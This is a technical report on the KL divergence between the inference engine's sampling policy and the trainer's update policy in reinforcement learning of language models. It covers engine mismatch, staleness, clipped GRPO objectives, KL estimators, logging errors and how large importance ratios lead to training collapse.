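# KL Divergence Between Sampling and Update Policies as a Warning of Collapse in Long Reinforcement-Learning Runs

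## How reinforcement learning of a language model works, and what a collapse looks like

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to a set of prompts, a program or another model scores each response, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers rely on it heavily to improve reasoning, because a program can often check the answer to a math problem or run a piece of code. Researchers call training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

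Most large-scale reinforcement learning systems run the language model in two programs, one that generates responses quickly and one that computes the weight updates. Even with the same weights loaded, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The copy being trained also receives updates that the copy that wrote the responses did not have. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Engineers plot it between the two copies because a widening gap may be a sign that a long run is about to fail.

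### One training step

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities this way is called a policy. Software stores the natural logarithm of a token's probability, called the token log-probability, which is 0 for a certain token, −0.69 for a token with probability 0.5, and −4.6 for one with probability 0.01. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of its token log-probabilities.

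Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of sixteen open-source training libraries, lists the phases of a training step in the company's trainer. The trainer uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), now a common algorithm for reinforcement learning of language models.

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts from a dataset.
2. The inference engine samples several responses to each prompt, token by token.
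3. A reward function scores each response, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
4. The trainer turns the scores into advantages.
5. The training engine runs the model over the responses and computes a loss and its gradient.
6. The optimizer changes the weights.
7. The trainer copies the new weights to the inference engine, and the next step begins.

An advantage measures how much better or worse a response did than some baseline. In GRPO, the baseline comes from the group of responses to the same prompt. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) gives the usual formula, which is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses to one problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token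 in a response is assigned that response's advantage. If all four earn the same reward, the model can't learn anything from comparing them, so some teams discard such groups. The developers of Mellum2 did this, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

### Why generation and training run in separate programs

Phase 2 takes most of the time, because the model must generate each token before it can start the next. Hugging Face gives the example of a batch of 64 prompts with 8 responses each. At 32,000 tokens per response, that is about 16 million tokens, which take some 45 minutes to generate on one H100 graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters and 3.7 hours for one with 32 billion. Engineers therefore use programs such as vLLM and SGLang for generation, which are designed to produce as many tokens per second as possible and do not compute gradients. Training engines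 such as FSDP (part of PyTorch) and Megatron (from Nvidia) must also store gradients and optimizer state, which they spread over many processors.

Training and inference engines also run the model differently. A training engine processes every position of a finished response in one pass, while an inference engine generates one token at a time and caches earlier results. Wang (2026), in *LLM RL Training-Rollout Mismatch*, adds that the two usually divide the model among processors differently, with inference engines splitting individual matrices and FSDP splitting the model by layer. These differences wouldn't change the results in exact arithmetic, but in finite-precision arithmetic the order of operations affects rounding, so the two engines compute slightly different probabilities.

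Usually the difference is tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two engines on one sentence by the open model Qwen3-8B, which begins "The problem states that". At most positions they agree almost to the last bit. At the fourth word, though, the inference engine ranked "that" first, while the training engine, with the same weights and preceding text, ranked a colon and line breaks first, with a log-probability of −0.577 (a probability of 0.56). Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw more extreme cases between vLLM and FSDP, in which one engine gave certain tokens a probability of 1 and the other gave them 0.

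### The policy gradient and the clipped objective

The simplest update rule, REINFORCE, follows the policy gradient:

gradient = average over responses y sampled from π_θ of [ A(y) × ∇ log π_θ(y) ]

Here π_θ is the model with weights θ, A(y) is the advantage, and ∇ log π_θ(y) is the direction in weight space that raises the response's log-probability fastest. A positive advantage pushes the weights in that direction, and a negative one pushes them the opposite way. The gradient norm is the length of the resulting vector.

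The average must be taken over responses from the policy being trained, but in practice the responses come from the inference engine. The standard correction weights each sample by an importance ratio, which is its probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. If the inference engine picks a token with probability 0.2 and the training engine would have picked it with probability 0.1, the token appears twice as often as it should, and a weight of 0.5 corrects for this.

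Importance ratios also let a trainer squeeze several updates out of one expensive batch. After the first update the model is no longer the one that wrote the responses, and PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits how far it can profitably move. For each token it maximizes

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ), with r = π_θ / π_old

where π_old is the model before the updates began and clip forces r into the stated interval. Take ε = 0.2. For a token with positive advantage, the expression goes flat once r passes 1.2, and the token stops contributing to the gradient. For a token with negative advantage this happens once r falls below 0.8. Nothing caps r on the high side when the advantage is negative: at r = 5 and A = −1 the minimum is −5, and the token pushes at full strength. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, single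 out this asymmetry as a leak through which large erroneous gradients can pass.

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but replaces its learned baseline with the group average. At the first update on a fresh batch, π_θ equals π_old, so every ratio r is 1 and clipping has no effect. A run that makes only one update per batch is therefore doing almost plain policy gradient, even if it nominally uses PPO or GRPO.

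### Three policies and two gaps

Two sets of weights and two engines make three policies worth distinguishing.

| Policy | Weights | Program that computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling policy, μ | Those that generated the response | Inference engine |
| Recomputed old policy, π_old | Those that generated the response | Training engine |
| Update policy, π_θ | Those now under training | Training engine |

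Before changing any weights, a trainer computes π_old by running the training engine over the sampled responses. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi et al., 2025) notes that this requires an extra forward pass, and that the standard GRPO gradient still does not correct for the difference between the engines.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the ratio between the update policy and the sampling policy into two factors:

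π_θ / μ = ( π_old / μ ) × ( π_θ / π_old )

The first factor, π_old/μ, is the engine mismatch, which arises when two programs compute different probabilities from the same weights. The second, π_θ/π_old, is the staleness, which arises when the weights change but the program stays the same. If a token had probability 0.50 under μ, 0.40 under π_old and 0.44 under π_θ, the engine mismatch is 0.8, the staleness is 1.1, and the full ratio is their product, 0.88. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add. Here the update has partly cancelled the numerical error, but on another token the two could compound.

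Engineers choose how much staleness to accept. When a trainer splits a batch into four mini-batches and updates the model after each, the last mini-batch is used to update a model three updates newer than the one that generated it. Running generation and training on separate pools of processors adds more staleness, since the inference engine can generate the next batch while the trainer is still processing the current one. The Mellum2 team trained this way and allowed no token to be more than two training steps older than the policy being updated. No comparable setting controls engine mismatch, which remains even when staleness is zero.

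The term "on-policy" therefore has two common meanings. Zheng and colleagues call a run on-policy when the weights that sampled the responses are the weights being updated, and their definition ignores differences between the engines. Yao and colleagues argue that such a run is still off-policy because μ and π_θ differ. From here on, this report follows Zheng and colleagues and uses "on-policy" to mean zero staleness.

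Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write a GRPO objective that includes both factors. The clip applies only to π_θ / π_old, and π_old / μ is a separate weight on each token, outside the clip. Ordinary GRPO omits this weight.

### KL divergence in a two-token example

A ratio describes one token. The KL divergence describes a whole distribution:

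KL(μ‖π) = sum over all tokens v of μ(v) × log( μ(v) / π(v) )

It is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Imagine a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no". The sampling policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the training engine gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Then

KL(μ‖π) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037

Reversing the two policies gives 0.044, so their order matters. Putting μ first suits this problem because the responses are sampled from μ. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and trainers usually keep only the probability of the sampled token. They therefore estimate the divergence by averaging log μ − log π over the sampled tokens.

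If μ instead gives "yes" 0.99 and "no" 0.01, and the training engine gives them 0.9999 and 0.0001, the divergence is 0.036, practically the same as before. But the two policies now disagree about "no" by a factor of 100 rather than 2, on a token that comes up once in a hundred draws. A small average can therefore include a few large disagreements, and this happens in real runs. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that in one GRPO run on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the mean gap between the engines was low in every batch, but the log-probabilities of some single tokens differed by nearly 1.0, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

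Many recipes also penalize the KL divergence between π_θ and a fixed earlier model to keep the model near its starting point. This reference KL normally compares two sets of weights inside the training engine, so it cannot reveal engine mismatch.

### Four runs that failed

Liu, Li and colleagues at ByteDance (September 2025) published the reward and gradient-norm curves of four failed GRPO runs on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-parameter model. They were training it for multi-turn tool use, where the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the output and carries on. Each step used 64 prompts with 16 responses each, 1,024 in all, and a learning rate of 1e-6. The on-policy variant made one update from all 1,024 responses, while the off-policy variant split them into four mini-batches of 256 and made one update from each.

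The runs learned normally for a while. Then the gradient norm, which had been unremarkable, rose sharply and the model collapsed. The group tried the standard remedies, and none helped. They began to suspect the underlying software rather than the algorithm because the on-policy runs failed too. With one update per batch there is no staleness, so engine mismatch is the only remaining gap between μ and π_θ. These failures show that collapse does not require staleness, but they do not by themselves prove that engine mismatch causes it. Liu and colleagues have since revised the post, limiting its claims to the runs that support them and correcting several derivations and readings of the figures. The original version is more reliable on the set-up and the general pattern of the failure than on the details.

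*LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025), a digest of this and related work, describes how four curves typically behave in a collapse. Reward climbs steadily, then drops or swings wildly. The gradient norm leaves its normal range. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the sampled text is under the training engine, spikes. Entropy, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, declines slowly, then fluctuates. Lu adds that identical code and settings can behave quite differently on different processors.

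A controlled comparison gives stronger evidence that the engines contribute to collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose log-probabilities match FSDP's bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM in otherwise identical on-policy REINFORCE runs. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

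Collapse can also be gradual. In the paper's GRPO experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, the training reward stayed at about 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and a recomputed π_old, the reward fell from 0.87 to roughly 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then fell again after about step 1,610 and was near zero by step 1,665. The gradient norm in that run spiked only after the first decline was well under way. When the trainer used the inference engine's recorded probabilities in place of π_old, the reward fell to around 0.4 but never went to zero, and the loss showed no comparable spikes.

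Runs can also collapse for reasons other than mismatch. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) lists collapses in several systems that train models to use tools, and attributes them to the way GRPO shifts the likelihood of responses. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* describes runs in which a penalty on long answers made response length and accuracy plunge together. Any of these collapses could look like the Qwen3-14B-Base failures on a plot of reward alone.

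## Choosing which policies to compare and estimating their divergence

Plotting the divergence between policies helps distinguish mismatch from other causes of collapse. But the result depends on which two policies the engineer compares, and training software doesn't always make that choice obvious.

### Three pairs of policies

Comparing μ with π_old isolates engine mismatch, comparing π_old with π_θ isolates staleness, and comparing μ with π_θ measures both together. On any one token, the log-ratios add:

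log μ − log π_θ = ( log μ − log π_old ) + ( log π_old − log π_θ )

For the earlier token with probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.44, the log-ratios add as 0.128 = 0.223 − 0.095. Averages of these log-ratios over the same tokens also add, but KL divergences do not. In the earlier two-token example, μ assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and π_old assigns 0.8 and 0.2. If an update moves π_θ back to 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(μ‖π_old) is 0.037 and KL(π_old‖π_θ) is 0.044, but KL(μ‖π_θ) is zero.

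The separate KL divergences don't add up to the total gap because each is averaged over its own first policy. KL(π_old‖π_θ) weights tokens by π_old, but the tokens in the batch came from μ. Averaged over draws from μ, log π_old − log π_θ is −0.037 in this example. This exactly offsets the engine mismatch, but it can't be a KL divergence because it is negative. To find which source is behind a rise in the total gap, an engineer should therefore keep the token log-ratios rather than subtract one KL curve from another.

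| Pair | What it measures | When to log it |
|---|---|---|
| μ and π_old | Engine mismatch | Once per batch, before the first update |
| π_old and π_θ | Staleness | At each mini-batch, from the forward pass of the update |
| μ and π_θ | Both together | At each mini-batch, from the same forward pass |

The inference engine has to record log μ as it samples, because a later pass over the same text can round differently. In *Rollout Correction*, a user guide for the open-source training library verl, Li (2025) notes that users must turn this recording on. Each update already computes the values for π_θ. If a trainer splits a batch into four mini-batches, staleness should be zero on the first and larger on each of the next three, so the last mini-batch is worth plotting separately. That curve still leaves out the final update, which comes after the last forward pass.

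In practice, the first reading may not be exactly zero. The verl contributor sahilpatelsp reported that FSDP and Megatron can return different log-probabilities when they process the same batch twice. A staleness reading close to the size of that difference does not show whether the weights have changed.

π_old is harder to obtain when generation and training run at the same time, because the trainer may have updated its weights between when a batch was generated and when it arrives. If the trainer then computes the "old" probabilities with its current weights, the comparison with μ includes some staleness as well as engine mismatch.

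Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a way to isolate the divergence caused by numerical precision. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to give shorter answers, with the trainer computing in 32-bit precision and vLLM in BF16, a coarser 16-bit format. At every step they ran a second forward pass inside the trainer, in BF16 on the current weights. Both trainer passes used the same weights, so any difference between them came from precision alone. The absolute difference in log-probability averaged 0.076 per token. When the trainer itself ran in BF16, the difference was exactly zero at all 100 steps.

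That zero does not show that the engines agreed, because both passes ran inside the trainer. Any other difference between the trainer's code and vLLM's went into the rest of the log-ratio, along with the real policy change. Comparing μ with a true π_old measures all causes of engine mismatch, not just the one this method measures.

The reference KL compares the current policy with a fixed earlier model, π_ref, which is not in any of the three pairs. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) writes it as KL(π_θ‖π_ref), multiplied by a coefficient and subtracted from the reward in the training objective. It normally grows as the model learns, and an engineer can tune how fast. Sampler-trainer KL is usually only a diagnostic, and it would stay at zero in an on-policy run with identical engines. A dashboard metric labeled only "KL" could be either one.

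### Recomputing the old probabilities or reusing the sampler's

PPO and GRPO need an old probability for the denominator of their clipped ratio. A trainer can recompute it with the training engine, which requires an extra forward pass and gives π_θ / π_old, or reuse the value the inference engine recorded, which gives π_θ / μ. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) calls these decoupled mode and bypass mode. "Bypass" is common elsewhere too, but most people call the first option recomputation.

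The choice matters for monitoring because trainers often compute a KL estimate from the ratio they already have. If the old log-probabilities are recomputed, both the numerator and denominator of that ratio come from the training engine, so the KL estimate can't reveal engine mismatch. In a run with one update per batch, it stays at zero, apart from error between repeated computations, however much vLLM's probabilities differ. In one failing run in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, this KL stayed nearly flat while the reward was already declining.

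Under bypass, the same formula gives the total gap between μ and π_θ, which combines engine mismatch and staleness. The trainer can't separate the two because it never computes π_old. An engineer who wants the speed of bypass can still measure engine mismatch alone by running the extra forward pass on an occasional batch before the update.

In verl, the metric named `kl` compares the rollout policy (μ) with the "training" policy. Li explains that "training" means π_old under recomputation and π_θ under bypass, so `kl` can measure different quantities in runs with different settings. The *Training-Inference-Mismatch* documentation for SWIFT, another library, defines `kl` as the divergence of vLLM's policy from π_θ.

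Software also tends to keep a variable called "old" in both modes. In bypass mode that variable is a copy of μ, so comparing it with μ gives zero even when the engines disagree. The verl library had a similar bug until November 2025, when szrlee (2025), one of its developers, fixed a condition that had computed the mismatch metrics in bypass mode instead of decoupled mode, "making them meaningless". A measured divergence of exactly zero is therefore a reason to check the code, unless the team has deliberately made the engines match bit for bit.

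### Estimating the divergence from sampled tokens

Schulman (2020) considers it reasonable to store only the sampled token's log-probability when KL is just a diagnostic. His note *Approximating KL Divergence*, which most libraries follow, derives estimators that need nothing more.

Let r = π / μ for a sampled token, where π is either π_old or π_θ. The first estimator is the familiar log μ − log π, which in this notation is

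k1 = −log r

For tokens drawn from the sampler μ, the log-ratio log(μ/π) is an unbiased estimate of KL(μ‖π), where π is the training engine's policy. But single values are negative whenever the training engine gives the token a higher probability than the sampler did. When the two policies are close, that happens about half the time, and the divergence is the small remainder after much larger positive and negative terms cancel.

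Schulman reduces the noise by adding a quantity whose average is known to be zero, a technique called a control variate. The average of r over draws from μ is

sum over all tokens v of μ(v) × π(v)/μ(v) = sum of π(v) = 1

so r − 1 averages zero. Adding λ(r − 1) to k1, for any fixed λ, leaves the average unchanged. It can lower the variance, because r − 1 is negative when −log r is positive and the other way round. The best λ depends on the full distributions and is hard to calculate. Schulman settles for λ = 1, because log r is never greater than r − 1. The result,

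k3 = (r − 1) − log r

is zero when r = 1 and positive for every other r. There is also a k2, which is ½(log r)². It is always positive too, but its average is not exactly the KL divergence.

Schulman tested all three on pairs of normal distributions with 10 million draws each. The table gives bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL.

| | True KL 0.005: bias | Standard deviation | True KL 0.5: bias | Standard deviation |
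|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At a true KL of 0.005, the standard error of a k1 average over 10,000 independent draws is 20/√10,000, or 20% of the true value. For k3 it is 1.4%. Over a million draws, the k1 error falls to 2%, which is good enough for most plots. So k3 is much better on small batches and when the engines' probabilities nearly match, while on large batches the two estimators should give similar readings if nothing else is wrong.

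But normal distributions that overlap this well are an easy test. Language models occasionally produce tokens for which r is 40 or 400. Because k3 includes r itself and k1 includes only its logarithm, a few such tokens can make k3 noisier than k1.

Both estimators work only if the tokens came from μ. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 computed on tokens from any other source is still non-negative but does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction. Strictly, this applies to every estimate of the divergence between π_old and π_θ, since the tokens came from μ, not π_old. Such an estimate is a fair approximation only while engine mismatch is small. For the opposite direction, KL(π‖μ), Schulman gives the estimator r log r − (r − 1), which uses the same samples.

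Shah and colleagues found that adding k3 to the reward as a reference-KL penalty led to collapse, and that adding k1 to the loss caused instability, because the estimators give biased gradients when used in these ways. These findings are no reason to avoid either estimator for monitoring, since a logged metric has no gradient and only the accuracy of its value matters.

Li notes that k3 is roughly half the variance of the log-ratio when divergences are small, so √(2 × KL) gives the typical size of the disagreement on a token. A KL of 0.0001 corresponds to about 1.4%, 0.001 to 4.5% and 0.01 to 14%. This helps to explain why clipping can be heavy even when the KL is modest. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) relays a report from the AI company Fireworks that clipping discarded about 45% of tokens in a run on the model GLM-5.2 with a KL of around 0.013.

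### Two large disagreements that cancel

The sampler might give token A a probability of 0.4 while the training engine gives it 0.01. For token B in the same batch, the values might be reversed.

| | μ | π | r | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 3.69 | 2.71 |
| Token B | 0.01 | 0.4 | 40 | −3.69 | 35.31 |
| Average | | | | 0 | 19.01 |

The engines disagree by a factor of 40 on both tokens, but in opposite directions, so the average k1 is zero and the average k3 is 19. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* reports the same kind of cancellation in a real run, where k1 on recomputed values was lower with vLLM than with the bit-identical engine.

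Token B's k3 value is thirteen times token A's because the r − 1 term is 39 for B and −0.975 for A. This asymmetry keeps the estimator unbiased. The sampler would pick a token like B only once in a hundred draws at that position, so each appearance must add a lot to the average. As a result, a spike in k3 usually comes from a token to which the sampler gave a low probability and the training engine a high one, while large disagreements in the other direction are hard to see.

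If both tokens are in a batch with 10,000 ordinary ones, on which the engines differ by 1%, half in each direction, the average k1 is still zero. The average k3 is 0.0039, almost all of it from the two tokens that are off by a factor of 40. The ordinary tokens contribute only 0.00005. The rule of thumb above would wrongly translate 0.0039 into a typical disagreement of about 9% on every token. If token A were the only outlier, the average k3 would be just 0.0003.

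Logging both averages costs almost nothing, but something about the tails has to go beside them.

### Averages, extremes and the full vocabulary

The most common summary is a mean over all response tokens in the batch, which gives long responses more weight. Suppose one response has 100 tokens with a mean k3 of 0.05, and another has 9,900 tokens with a mean of 0.001. The token mean is 0.0015. Averaging within each response first and then across responses gives 0.0255, about 17 times as much. The token mean measures how far apart the engines are on an average token, while the response mean makes it easier to notice when some responses are much worse than others.

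A third option is to sum the token terms over the response. As Shah and colleagues explain, the expected value of this sum is the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses. It grows with length, so a token mean of 0.001 adds up to 10 over a 10,000-token response. Published figures are comparable only when they use the same summary, and researchers don't always report which one they used.

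For a single response, the mean k1 equals the difference in log perplexity between the training engine and the sampler. Both verl and SWIFT log this difference with its maximum and minimum across the batch, which makes it quick to find and read the worst response. SWIFT's documentation says a positive `log_ppl_diff` means the training policy assigns lower probability than the sampler, but the formula in verl's guide gives a negative value in that case, so it is worth checking the code before comparing their values.

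The maximum of |log r| over tokens can reveal large differences that the mean averages away. In the batch of 10,002 tokens above, it is 3.69. But the maximum depends on a single token and tends to rise with the number of tokens, so it can increase just because responses are longer. A high quantile is steadier but can miss the problem altogether. The 99.9th percentile in that batch is 0.01, because only two of the tokens are bad. Counting the tokens beyond a fixed limit, such as |log r| > 1, avoids both difficulties.

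Using |log r| also catches tokens whose ratios are far below 1, which the maximum of r misses. The maximum identifies token B but not token A, whose ratio of 0.025 appears only in the minimum. Before reporting token-level ratios, verl limits log r to between −20 and 20, so a reported maximum of about 5 × 10⁸ means that log r reached the limit and the true ratio could be any larger value.

Sorting tokens by probability is also useful. At step 50 of its mismatched run, Hugging Face found precision gaps of 0.5 to 1.0 on tokens with log-probabilities below −20, about 50 times the gap on common tokens. A sampler change that makes rare tokens more frequent could therefore raise the average divergence even if the engines stay the same.

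Computing KL over the full vocabulary removes the randomness that comes from which token the sampler picked. In the earlier example, μ gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the training engine gives them 0.9999 and 0.0001. One draw of k1 is −0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and 4.6 in the other, while the full calculation gives 0.036 every time. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* builds on this idea, known as Rao–Blackwellization, because the usual sampled estimate has high variance and can be negative.

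The obstacle is storage, because Qwen3-0.6B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The 16-million-token batch described earlier would require about 2.5 trillion probabilities per policy, or 5 terabytes at two bytes each. A random sample of 10,000 positions needs only 3 gigabytes per policy and is enough for a periodic check.

Estimation is also harder because inference engines normally return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. An answer in the vLLM forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?* suggests filling in a default such as −100 or −9999 for the missing ones. A single −9999 in a batch of 10,000 would shift the mean k1 by about 1, though such defaults may be harmless in other uses. It is safer to pool all the missing tokens into one "other" token that holds the remaining probability. Merging tokens never increases a KL divergence, so the result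 is a lower bound on the true value.

### Logging errors that look like divergence

Some apparent divergence comes from the way the software records probabilities. Comparing the averages of k1 and k3 can detect part of this without extra measurements. Since k3 − k1 = r − 1 for every token, the difference between the averages is the mean ratio minus one, which should be close to zero. A single token like B can move it away from zero in one batch, but a steady offset over many batches suggests that the recorded probabilities are not the ones the sampler used.

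Temperature is the usual culprit. Samplers divide the model's raw scores by a temperature before turning them into probabilities, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens likelier. Suppose the model gives two tokens 0.8 and 0.2, and the sampler uses a temperature of 0.5, so that it actually draws them with probabilities 0.94 and 0.06. The two engines agree perfectly. The readings then depend only on who applies the temperature:

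| Sampler records | Trainer computes | Mean k1 | Mean k3 | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With temperature | With temperature | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With temperature | Without | 0.081 | 0.081 | 1 |
| Without | With temperature | −0.081 | 0.044 | 1.12 |
| Without | Without | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the sampler records raw values and the trainer applies the temperature, k3 gives a plausible 0.044, and only the negative k1 and the mean ratio reveal the mistake. When neither side applies it, every statistic shows a perfect match, even though the tokens came from a sharper distribution than the one the trainer is using. No statistic computed from the recorded values can detect this error, so someone has to check the settings.

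This has happened in practice. Yao and colleagues found that version 1 of vLLM's engine did not directly return the adjusted probabilities it had used for sampling, and they patched it to do so. Hugging Face's *vLLM V0 to V1* describes the same problem in PipelineRL, a training library that needed adjusted values when vLLM returned raw ones by default. Changing the setting `logprobs-mode` to `processed_logprobs` removed the offset, and the mean ratio settled very near 1.0 in all three test runs. The training curves still differed from the reference, so the logging error had been hiding a separate problem in the inference engine. A vLLM code change made that setting return the final values, after temperature and any filtering, because reinforcement learning may need them. Hugging Face's trainer code divides the logits by the temperature before it computes log-probabilities.

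Top-p sampling causes a subtler error. It keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If the kept tokens hold 0.95 of the probability and the trainer uses the full vocabulary, r is 0.95 on every sampled token. Then k1 is 0.051, which is the true divergence, but k3 is only 0.0013. k3 is too low because r − 1 averages zero only if the sampler can produce every token to which the training engine gives some probability, and top-p excludes some of those tokens. Turning off top-p during training avoids the error. Otherwise the trainer has to apply the same filter.

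The average divergence should include only tokens that the model generated, so the mask must exclude the prompt, the padding and any text returned by a tool. If responses average 2,000 tokens and the software pads them to 8,000 with zeros, an average over all positions shows a quarter of the real divergence. If the trainer drops tokens on which the policies disagree, the metric should use the mask from before that step. Otherwise it will miss the worst cases. The two sets of log-probabilities must also be aligned token by token. A model's output at one position predicts the next token, and shifting one list by a single place produces enormous ratios unrelated to the engines.

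Multi-turn conversations can introduce errors even with a correct mask. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* gives the example of a model that generates "Skinny" as two tokens. The software converts them to text, then back into a single token on the next call. The trainer therefore scores later tokens using a different context from the sampler's. Passing token IDs instead of text between calls prevents this.

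Finally, storing log-probabilities in BF16 introduces rounding error. BF16 keeps eight significant bits, so its values are 0.031 apart near a log-probability of −4.6 and 0.125 apart near −20. Rounding can therefore change a token's ratio by 1.6% near −4.6 and 6% near −20. The mean KL hardly changes (rounding at −4.6 adds about 0.00004 to k3), but the maximum does, and the readings can't be used to confirm that two engines match exactly. Even in 32-bit arithmetic, computing k3 as exp(x) − 1 − x, with x = log r, loses accuracy when x is around 0.0001. Using expm1 to compute exp(x) − 1 directly fixes most of that.

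The best time to look for such errors is before the first weight update, when staleness is zero. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* (2026) describes a case from image-generation training in which software computed log-probabilities from 32-bit samples but stored those samples in BF16. At step 1, the mean ratio was 0.99996, slightly below 1, the KL was inflated, and every clipped value was on the low side.

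## How a small divergence becomes exploding ratios and gradients

A KL divergence of 0.0002 per token means the probabilities that the two policies assign to a sampled token typically differ by about 2%. This difference hardly matters in a short answer, but it can ruin an update when a response runs to thousands of tokens, because the reward depends on the whole response and the response's importance ratio is the product of its token ratios.

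### What the token-level objective leaves out

To correct exactly for sampling from μ instead of π_θ, a trainer would weight each response by

w(y) = π_θ(y) / μ(y) = r_1 × r_2 × … × r_T

where r_t is the ratio π_θ/μ on token t and T is the number of tokens. Every token in the response would get this same weight. Zheng and colleagues consider the exact gradient usually unworkable, because w varies over such a wide range. The common alternative is to weight each token by its own r_t alone.

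Their December 2025 paper explains when this is justified. Write each ratio as 1 + δ_t, where δ_t is small. Multiplying out gives

w = 1 + (sum of all δ_t) + (sum of δ_i × δ_j over all pairs) + higher terms

The token-level objective keeps the first two terms and drops the rest, so it is a first-order approximation to the response-level objective. In its gradient, each token is weighted by its own ratio but not by those of the other tokens. The ratios of earlier tokens would correct for how often the update policy reaches that point in the text, and the ratios of later tokens would correct for how often it continues in the way that earned the reward.

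The pair terms matter once there are enough of them. In the verl documentation, Li gives the example of a ratio of 1.1 on every token, which multiplies to 2.6 over 10 tokens and 13,780 over 100. The first-order values are 2 and 11. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, so a fairer test lets each δ be +0.02 or −0.02 at random. The table shows responses one standard deviation above and below the average.

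| Tokens | Sum of δ | First-order weight | Exact weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.63 | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | −0.63 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | +2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | −2 | −1 | 0.02 |

The approximation is decent at 1,000 tokens but useless at 10,000, where it makes one of the weights negative, which is impossible for a ratio of probabilities. It holds while T × δ² is well below 1. Since the KL per token is about δ²/2, this condition can be monitored through the KL summed over the response, which is 0.2 at 1,000 tokens and 2 at 10,000. Engine mismatch and staleness both affect r_t, so either can break the approximation.

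### Bias and variance

A mismatched gradient can be wrong on average, or right on average but very noisy. The two-token vocabulary from earlier shows both. The sampler gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while the training engine gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0, the baseline is the sampler's mean reward of 0.9, and only the raw score for "yes" can be adjusted. The true gradient is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

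| Weight on each sample | Average gradient | Standard deviation per sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| π/μ | 0.16 | 0.43 |

The estimate averages little more than half the true value if the ratio is left out, and a larger batch reduces the noise but not this error. Including the ratio corrects the average but doubles the scatter.

Li and Liu (2025) treat bias and variance as separate ways for training to fail. Bias pushes the optimizer toward the wrong solution, while variance stalls it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, write out the underlying inequality for one step of plain gradient ascent:

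expected progress ≥ η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇J‖² + η(1 − Lη)⟨∇J, bias⟩ − (Lη²/2)(variance + ‖bias‖²)

Here η is the learning rate, ∇J is the true gradient, and L limits how quickly that gradient can change as the weights move. The middle term is positive if the bias points the same way as the gradient and negative if it points against it. A bias equal and opposite to the gradient cancels all the progress at any learning rate. The variance term shrinks with η², faster than the progress does, so smaller steps help much more against noise than against bias.

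Li and Liu measure the two with different divergences. For bias they use the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of |π(v) − μ(v)| over all tokens v. If some quantity always lies between −M and M, switching from one policy to the other changes its average by at most 2M × TV. For variance they use the chi-square divergence,

χ² = average of (π/μ)² over samples from μ, minus 1

which is exactly the variance of the ratio, because the ratio averages 1.

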